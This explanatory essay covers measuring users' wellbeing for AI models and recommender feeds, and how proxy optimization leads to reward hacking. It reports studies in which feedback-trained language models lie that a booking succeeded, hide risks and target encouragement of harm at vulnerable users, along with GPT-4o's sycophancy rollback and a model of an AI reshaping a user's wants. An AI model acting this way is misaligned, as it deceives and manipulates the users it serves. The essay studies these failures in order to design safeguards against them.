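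Users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. The audit shows that ranking by engagement does little to serve users' stated wishes. It doesn't show which of their own clicks users would disown, because it compared two feeds rather than each person's clicks and answers.

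Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed from the same tweets. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. So reports have their own biases, although there were only about twenty tweets to choose from.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at different kinds of engagement separately. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and calculated how well each person's ranking of the values matched the posts in their feed. Posts from accounts that people followed matched fairly well, with an average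 correlation of 0.30.

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's likes and reposts fit their stated values, but their replies hardly did. People may reply to a post because it annoys them, and X's algorithm at one time gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this led the algorithm to show people posts they argue with, but they did not test that explanation causally. The engagement data also came from only 149 people, and few of their actions were replies. A replication again found a negative correlation between promoted posts and Democrats' values, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

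X has since changed its algorithm. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the company's former head of product said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of infuriating posts in people's feeds, and that giving extra weight to replies to friends' posts had greatly reduced the problem. This is a company insider's account, but it fits the researchers' explanation. An assistant could make a similar mistake by counting every message from the student as a sign of interest, including "this hint makes no sense".

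*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people set up a feed according to their own values, its order was unrelated to that of their engagement feed.

Two studies of news compared stated interests with behavior more directly. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave 20 young Americans a minute to scroll through eight posts. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage more with them. The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between coins and engagement, so the study can describe such gaps but not how common they are.

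In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of records from a news app. For 77 percent of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. The figure was still 62 percent when Park matched users' clicks with other users' interests, so the 77 percent is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. About 65 percent of clicks came through the app's headline sections, where an article's prominence may matter as much as its topic. The records show which articles people opened, but not whether they read them.

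None of these studies measured whether following people's words left them better off. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But with the ones based on their ideal preferences, they felt that their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. People's reports of enjoyment agreed with their choices, but their later judgments did not, so the conflict is not always between choices and reports.

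### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model such conflicts by giving a user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever comes next, while a reflective self weighs whether the time is worth it. A platform that measures only engagement cannot determine which self kept the user there.

A simplified version shows the consequences. Suppose a session contains n useful minutes, each worth v to the reflective self. The impulsive self then keeps going for another m minutes that are worth nothing. Every minute costs W, the value of what she could have done instead. The session's value to the reflective self is

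$$U = n\,(v - W) - m\,W$$

The table uses invented values of v = 2 and W = 1.

| Useful minutes | Extra minutes | Total time | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | −1 |

Measuring only time can't distinguish the two 15-minute sessions, though one is worth three times as much as the other. If a designer makes the app harder to put down, time spent rises from 10 minutes to 15 while value falls by half. Once the value drops below zero, the reflective self has reason to delete the app. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

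To find out what the reflective self wants, a designer needs evidence from moments when that self makes the choice. The 2023 preprint of the Twitter audit mentions a method by Agarwal and others that uses people's returns to a platform as such evidence. Whether the student opens the assistant again the next day may be better evidence of its value to her than how long she stayed, though people also return out of habit.

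The model gives priority to what a person wants on reflection, which is a judgment about which of their wishes count. A student who plans three hours of statistics on Sunday but spends one of them talking to her roommate may have made a bad plan rather than had a lapse.

### Which word the question uses

Trusting reports raises a problem even when people know exactly how they feel. Bernheim and colleagues call it the aggregation problem. They imagine Norman, who has only two feelings that matter. His hunger reads 3 and his fatigue reads 6, where higher numbers are better. If someone asks how happy he is and he says 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue:

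$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6 = 4 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 6 = 5$$

If someone asks how satisfied he is and he says 5, he has done the opposite. Perhaps "happy" makes him think of a full stomach and "satisfied" of having energy. Nothing about his evening changed between the two questions. The weights come from his associations with each word, and there is no reason those should match how much he cares about each feeling.

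Bernheim and colleagues argue that we have no grounds for assuming that people have an overall feeling of wellbeing, that such a feeling captures everything they care about, or that a particular word gets them to report it. If an assistant asks the student only whether she had a good evening, and she was calm but bored, her answer will depend on what she takes "good" to mean.

### Let choices set the weights

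Bernheim and colleagues propose a hybrid method that takes feelings from reports and their weights from choices:

1. For each option in a set of choices, ask the person what feelings she expects from it.
2. Use her choices to estimate how much weight she gives each feeling.
3. Ask about her feelings in situations that someone else might put her in, and apply the same weights.

Suppose the student rates two feelings, satisfaction and tension, from 0 to 10. She expects a long problem to bring 2 points more satisfaction than a short one and 1 point more tension, and she chooses it 73 percent of the time. She expects a timed quiz to bring 1 point more satisfaction than an ordinary exercise and 2 points more tension, and she chooses it 27 percent of the time. Under the softmax formula with β = 1, those percentages correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1, so

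$$2w_S + w_T = 1, \qquad w_S + 2w_T = -1$$

The solution is w_S = 1 and w_T = −1, which means that a point of tension cancels a point of satisfaction.

The assistant can now compare two evenings on which she solves the same problem herself. When a button for the full answer is available, she reports a satisfaction of 6 and a tension of 4, so the evening scores 2. When the assistant has removed the button, she reports 5 and 1, so the evening scores 4. She is better off without the button, and her choices alone could not have shown this.

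Step 2 uses the feelings she expects, because those guide her choice even if she is wrong about them. Step 3 uses the feelings she actually has. The method can therefore separate her goals from her errors of prediction, but it doesn't correct for lapses of self-control. If she made the choices in step 2 on impulse, the weights will reflect her impulses, so an assistant should estimate the weights from choices she had time to consider.

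### Dividing a few dollars

To test the method, Bernheim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people online to divide small sums with a partner. In the computer choices, a computer assigned the split. In the dictator games, the participant picked one of two splits, such as $2 each or $4 for herself and nothing for the partner. In the opt-out games, she could enter a dictator game or take a fixed payment. If she took the payment, the partner never learned about the game.

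Participants rated each outcome from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The next table shows how much a participant's chance of choosing an option changed when one of its ratings went from 1 to 5 and the others stayed the same.

| Rating | Change in the chance of choosing the option |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | +39 points |
| Happiness | +31 points |
| Financial satisfaction | +28 points |
| Sense of fairness | +2 points (not significant) |
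| Pride | +1 point (not significant) |
| Sense of unfairness | −10 points |
| Guilt | −13 points |

Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction still mattered once the model included happiness and satisfaction, so those two broad ratings don't capture everything people want. They seem to reflect pleasant feelings more fully than unpleasant ones, so someone who relied on them would underestimate how much people want to avoid guilt.

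The researchers then converted wellbeing into dollars by comparing each outcome with a sum that the computer assigned to the participant while the partner got nothing. By this measure, taking $4 when the alternative was $2 each was worth only $2.31 on average. Overall, participants valued the less equal splits $1.03 more when the computer picked them than when they made the choice themselves. For the more equal splits, the difference was $0.37.

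People's choices therefore overstated how good equal splits, relative to unequal ones, would be for them if someone else imposed the split. The difference averaged $0.80, which is large when the stakes are about $4. A planner who copied people's choices would overestimate the share who are better off with the more equal split by 7 to more than 15 percent, depending on the game.

The opt-out games also suggest that valuing a choice by what people would accept to avoid it can be misleading. When the options were $2 for each player or $4 for one and nothing for the other, this method valued playing the game at $4.11, compared with $5.01 under the hybrid method. Opting out was unpleasant, and having the chance to opt out made the game less pleasant. In a game where the equal split paid less, the two methods gave similar values, $3.82 and $3.88.

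### How far to trust the method

The method works only if the weights stay the same from one situation to another. Bernheim and colleagues estimated them from the opt-out games alone and used them to predict choices in the dictator games. The predictions were about as accurate as those from weights estimated on the dictator games themselves. Only the weight on financial satisfaction differed noticeably, and it was higher in the opt-out games. This is good evidence of stability, but the two games are very similar, so it doesn't show whether the student weighs tension the same way in a quiz and at bedtime.

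The ratings also have to cover every feeling that matters. If they missed one that favored equal splits, people would choose those splits more often than the ratings predict. The researchers found almost no difference of this kind. They also found that two underlying factors accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the seven ratings and predicted choices nearly as well as all seven. This second result is weaker evidence that the ratings cover everything, because an analysis of seven ratings can't detect a feeling that none of them measures. The student, for example, might resent the assistant for removing the button. If it asked only about satisfaction and tension, it would miss her resentment and wrongly conclude that she was better off.

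People might also adjust their ratings to justify what they have just chosen. To check, the researchers asked a separate group of about 200 people to rate before choosing, and the results barely changed.

The method's most debatable assumption is that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. On this view, a friend's suffering can affect someone's welfare by making her feel bad, but nothing she never becomes aware of can affect it. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious and cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment as an objection.

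The assumption is harmless for the student's wish to enjoy the hour but poorly suited to her wish to understand. The method would rate a misleading explanation as highly as a sound one if both left her equally satisfied and the mistake never made her feel worse. An assistant could also weigh a result that isn't a feeling, such as her expected score on an unaided test, much as the residency study did with prestige. It could then estimate from her choices how much she cares about the score itself, and use a real test to find out whether she achieved it.

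### Clicks and answers as signs of one value

The hybrid method needs many ratings. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) take a less demanding approach. They treat an item's value to a person as a latent variable, and her clicks and survey answers as noisy signs of it. The 2023 preprint describes the aim as using passive engagement only to the extent that it matches and predicts what people say they want.

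Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the student values long explanations and starts at even odds. The rates below are invented.

| | If she values them | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opens one | 60% | 40% |
| Says she wants more | 80% | 30% |

If the signs are independent once we know what she values, the assistant can multiply their probabilities. Suppose she opens an explanation but says she doesn't want more. The probability that she values explanations is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12/0.40 = 30 percent. If she ignores it but says she wants more, the probability is 0.32/0.50 = 64 percent. Her answer counts for more than her choice in both cases because it is the better sign at the assumed rates.

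Someone still has to decide what the hidden variable represents. If we swap the names of the two columns, the model fits the data equally well, but the assistant would conclude that she values what she says she doesn't want. A designer can prevent this by requiring at least one sign, such as an explicit answer, to point in a known direction. This means trusting reports to some extent, which the data can't justify.

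The model also treats every disagreement as noise around a single value. That is reasonable when the student clicks on an explanation by accident or answers a survey carelessly, but not when her click and her answer express different goals. If she opens full solutions because she wants to go to bed, but says she prefers hints because she wants to learn, an average of the two describes neither goal. The assistant would do better to record both goals and ask her which matters more tonight.

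## Prevent a measurable proxy from replacing the goal

Once an assistant can collect the student's ratings, answers and clicks, its designer may want to train it to raise them. These measures are proxies for how her evening went. They are informative partly because nobody has tried to raise them yet, so training the assistant to do so can make them less informative.

Suppose the assistant can divide ten units of effort between explaining and praise. Each unit of explaining raises the student's understanding by 1 and her rating of the session by 1. Each unit of praise raises her rating by 2 but doesn't change her understanding. An assistant that maximizes the rating spends all ten units on praise, which raises the rating by 20 and teaches her nothing. Ten units of explaining would raise both her rating and her understanding by 10.

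The rating could still have looked like a good measure beforehand. The first four rows show evenings with an assistant that nobody has trained on ratings.

| Evening | Effort on explaining | Effort on praise | Gain in understanding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Wednesday | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Thursday | 9 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| After training on ratings | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

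From Monday to Thursday, understanding and ratings correlate at 0.95. These evenings differ mainly in how much the assistant explained, so a high rating meant a good explanation. The designer could not see how praise affects ratings because the data contained too little of it.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this pattern relative to a base policy, which is a way of behaving that came before the optimization. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the example, average understanding falls from 6 to 0, so the trained assistant is reward hacking. If it had put seven units into explaining and three into praise, it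 would not be reward hacking, although she could have learned more.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized the cars for average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

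Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward R must improve when a new policy π replaces the base policy π₀ and raises the proxy R̃:

$$G_R \;\ge\; \frac{G_{\tilde R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

G is the rise in a reward's average from π₀ to π, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. Suppose training makes half of all evenings like Thursday and a sixth like each of the others. The average rating rises from 7 to 8.33 and χ² is 1/3, so the formula guarantees that understanding rises by at least 0.68. The actual rise is 1. If training also produced evenings of pure praise, which never occurred under the base policy, χ² would be infinite and the formula would guarantee nothing.

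The suggested formula for the objective is the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table shows the true reward in four of the researchers' tests, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength.

| | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
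| Blood sugar control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Language model replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tests. In the language model test, however, the "true" reward was the score from a larger reward model, which is itself a proxy. Finding the best penalty and estimating r both require some access to the true reward, so a designer would have to test students' understanding on a fair number of ordinary evenings before training on their ratings. The penalty also discourages an unusually good teacher along with a flatterer, because ten units of explaining never occurred under the base policy either.

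### Flattery, unwanted routes and changed wants

An assistant can raise a score for an inner state in at least three ways that the person would not want. The simplest is to change her report without changing the state, as praise does in the example. People can feel that they have learned when they have not, so an assistant can easily give them a false sense of understanding.

An assistant can also change the state itself in a way the student rejects. If she wants to be calm before bed, a sedative slipped into her tea would make her calm, and her report would be true. Hiding the deadline for the exercise would be a milder case. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, is an extreme case. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do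 things, not just experience doing them. Critics reply that people may refuse only because they are attached to the lives they already have. Whoever is right, if the student would object to the sedative on being told about it, that is enough reason for the assistant not to use it.

The last way is to change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard decision model so that the person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can influence those changes. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. By his original standards, the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them is ahead by the third step, so its best policy is to convert him.

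Any designer who trains an assistant over a long period has to decide whether the person's current, earlier or later evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. Here are five of those answers, applied to the student.

| Wants that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Changing her wants early pays off if the new ones are easier to satisfy |
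| Those she had at the start | The assistant holds her to them after she has good reason to change her mind |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections don't count, so the assistant has a free hand to change her |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | It gets no credit for helping her to want better things |
| All those she might come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only plan that qualifies |

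Banning all influence would be a mistake, because a good teacher often makes students want to know more. Carroll and colleagues note that changing people is much of the point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. They also show that the same formal model can describe manipulation or a welcome change, depending on how it is interpreted, so the model alone is not enough to determine the right choice.

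A perfect measure would solve only the first of these problems. If a meter could read the student's calm, understanding and satisfaction without error, praise would no longer raise the reading for understanding, but the sedative would still raise the reading for calm because she really would be calm. If the assistant's target were her satisfaction with her progress, it could persuade her that statistics isn't worth the trouble, and the meter would correctly show that she was satisfied. If its target were her understanding, it would gain nothing by lowering her ambitions, but it would have a reason to make her care more about statistics than about sleep. The designer can't learn from more accurate measurement which routes to the target and which changes in herself the student would accept.

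### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced several of these failures by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings afterward, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this second setting unrealistic.

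They then set up a therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users were likely to reward encouragement of harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking at all.

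These users were language models, so the experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it does so in practice. Evidence from real users came in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

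The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ten-unit example shows how a shift in weights can increase flattery. Suppose the assistant's reward is the rating plus w times her understanding. A unit of explaining then earns 1 + w and a unit of praise earns 2, so the assistant only explains if w is 1.1 and only praises if w is 0.9. Real training changes behavior more gradually, but a modest change in weights can still have a large effect.

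OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of ratings from the effects of other changes, including changes to how the model used memory. Its account of the release decision is clearer. In small trials before the release, users liked the new version, and the company's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It had therefore used approval both to train the model and to check it, and that check can't detect flattery that wins approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

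Meta ran a more controlled test on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1 percent of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimized for hearts, the program's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts. The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

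| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on hearts, the model also began to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, which probably explains these endings. The model learned to produce the warm goodbye that used to follow a good conversation. The hearts were real, so the prediction had not failed, but the link between hearts and being helped had weakened.

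### Following advice and keeping company

A measure can be a poor proxy even before anyone optimizes it. One possible proxy for whether advice helps people is whether they act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this proxy with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

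Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. Right after the conversation, they had scored 0.09 points lower than the control group on a combined measure of wellbeing. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may already have been readier to make changes.

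If a company had measured success by whether people followed the advice, it would have counted three quarters of these cases as successes, though the trial found no sign of a lasting benefit over small talk. The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless, because it covered only one conversation, relied on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice, and had no comparison group that went without a conversation.

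Longer use of a flattering chatbot may harm people in ways they don't notice in any one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the flattering version felt better after conversations and more understood by it. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but the random assignment makes it reasonable to think the flattery caused it.

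Evidence about companion chatbots covers a longer period but is weaker on causes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second, and heavier use at the second was associated with less in-person time with others and lower wellbeing. The estimated links between early use and later wellbeing, through continued use, were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations.

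Only 439 people completed the second survey, a loss of 62.9 percent, mostly because participants had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively and reported lower wellbeing at the start than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured. They also didn't assign people to use a companion. They measured later use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use rather than resulted from it. The study gives a company reason to doubt that heavy use means users are doing well, but it can't show that the use harmed them.

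### A mode optimized for long-term wellbeing

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at the user's long-term wellbeing instead of her approval of the next reply. The mode is meant for personal advice and support, not for coding or summaries. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the assistant disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, based on her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

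To find out whether the mode works, the company would ask consenting users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress toward their goals. It would use the answers first for evaluation, and for training only after validating them. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is just busy. Each comforting reply is harmless, and a rater who sees only one would approve of it, but over several weeks the replies may delay an honest look at the situation. A trainer could compare whole conversations by how they turned out, but such labels are slow and expensive to collect. It would be cheaper to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement, but researchers would first need to confirm that those features predict the outcomes.

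The first objection is that this is paternalistic because somebody has to decide what counts as wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, see its reasons and can leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. But if the choice is left to users, many of the people a wellbeing mode might help could leave it off. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people briefly try all three of their chatbots, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. These people didn't know how the chatbots differed or what the effects might be, so a clearly labeled wellbeing mode might attract more of them.

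A second objection is that the proposal only replaces a fast proxy with a slower one. A questionnaire two weeks later is still a self-report, and an assistant that talks to someone every day has many chances to influence her answers. It could reduce her regret about a bad decision by persuading her that the decision was good. Carroll and colleagues found that longer horizons expose tricks such as clickbait, which eventually erodes users' trust in a website, but also give slow influence more time to work.

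Delaying the rating helps when false effects fade faster than real ones. Suppose that after two weeks a unit of praise adds only 0.5 to the student's rating, while a unit of explaining still adds 1. An assistant that maximizes the later rating will then explain rather than praise. But if each unit of convincing her that she has a gift for statistics adds a lasting 1.5, it will do that instead. In response to a related worry about measurement, Anderson and colleagues argue that companies already optimize for engagement, which is a worse target. That is a fair reason to try the delayed rating, but it also needs safeguards.

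### Safeguards and what each one catches

| Safeguard | Flattery | Unwanted route | Changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat low scores as an alarm and don't reward high ones | Removes the reward for it | Catches it if she dislikes the result | No |
| Keep an independent measure out of training | Catches it | No | No |
| Check outcomes later | Catches it if the effect fades | Catches later side effects | Rarely |
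| Withdraw the assistant | Catches borrowed performance | Catches effects that need constant renewal | No |
| Remove the incentive to act through her state | Yes, for known routes | Yes, for known routes | Removes the direct incentive |
| Let her inspect and correct the goal | Partly | Catches it if she also sees the method | Catches it if she sees her earlier goals |

Ratings are more reliable for detecting problems than as a target. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may only mean that the reply was agreeable. If the student's enjoyment drops sharply, the assistant can ask what happened. Once she is reasonably content, it gets no reward for increasing her enjoyment, so it gains nothing from praise. A designer can undo this without noticing by repeatedly releasing whichever version sets off the fewest warnings, because that selection makes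 avoiding warnings the target.

An independent measure, such as an unaided test on a few evenings, would expose the flatterer in the ten-unit example. This measure has to stay out of training, or the assistant may learn to coach her for that particular test. Averages can also miss harm to a small group. If an assistant lowers the scores of 2 percent of its users by 5 points on a 10-point scale and doesn't affect the rest, the average drops by only 0.1. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations from the people the model was trained on, since general tests missed the targeted behavior.

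Later checks need a comparison group. Without the people who talked about hobbies, Luettgau and colleagues could have credited the advice with gains it didn't cause. People's feelings about an assistant also change just from using it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days, with or without personalization. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on personalization. If the student feels closer to her assistant on Friday than on Monday, that is little evidence that its new features are helping her.

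Withdrawing the assistant for a week shows which benefits last without it. If she can still recognize paired data, she has learned something. If it had been reassuring her and she is now more anxious than before, her calm depended on that reassurance continuing. But losing a benefit on withdrawal isn't always a bad sign. Glasses aren't harmful just because people see badly without them. The test is therefore informative only about goals she wants to achieve independently. It also can't detect whether the assistant has changed what she wants, since a student it has talked out of statistics will be content without the assistant or statistics.

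Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and others proposed in 2022, try to remove the incentive itself. The designer draws a diagram of how the assistant's actions affect its reward and excludes the effects that pass through a sensitive part of the person, such as her wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar objective, which scores the assistant by the wants she would have had if it had done nothing:

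$$\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no assistance})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first factor is the probability that she would have wants θ at time t without the assistant's help, and the second is how well what actually happens satisfies those wants. Talking her out of statistics no longer improves the score, because the score uses the wants she would have had without the assistant. The assistant could still change her wants as a side effect of something else that raises the score, or to achieve something her unassisted self would have valued.

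Inner-state goals add a complication, because the student often wants her state to change. If the designer excluded every effect that passes through her mind, the assistant would have no reason to teach her. The designer has to exclude some of these effects and count others. In the ten-unit example, the reward would count only the part of the rating that comes from better understanding. Explaining would then earn 1 per unit and praise would earn nothing, so the assistant would explain. But the designer would need to know how much of each rating came from understanding and how much from flattery, and finding that out is as hard as the original measurement problem.

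The student can help with that if the assistant shows her what it has inferred. It might display "You want to understand pairing, and tonight you want to stop by eleven", with a button to change either part. She can quickly spot a wrong goal, and if the assistant also lists its methods, such as hiding the deadline, she can reject those. A correction should change the assistant's estimate of her goal without counting as a penalty, because an assistant that lost reward for each correction would have reason to write summaries too vague to correct. If the assistant has already changed what she wants, she may sincerely approve the new goal, so it should also show her what she said she wanted in September and ask whether she is glad of the change. Her answer could still reflect the assistant's influence, and a friend or teacher who doesn't depend on the assistant may be better able to notice that.
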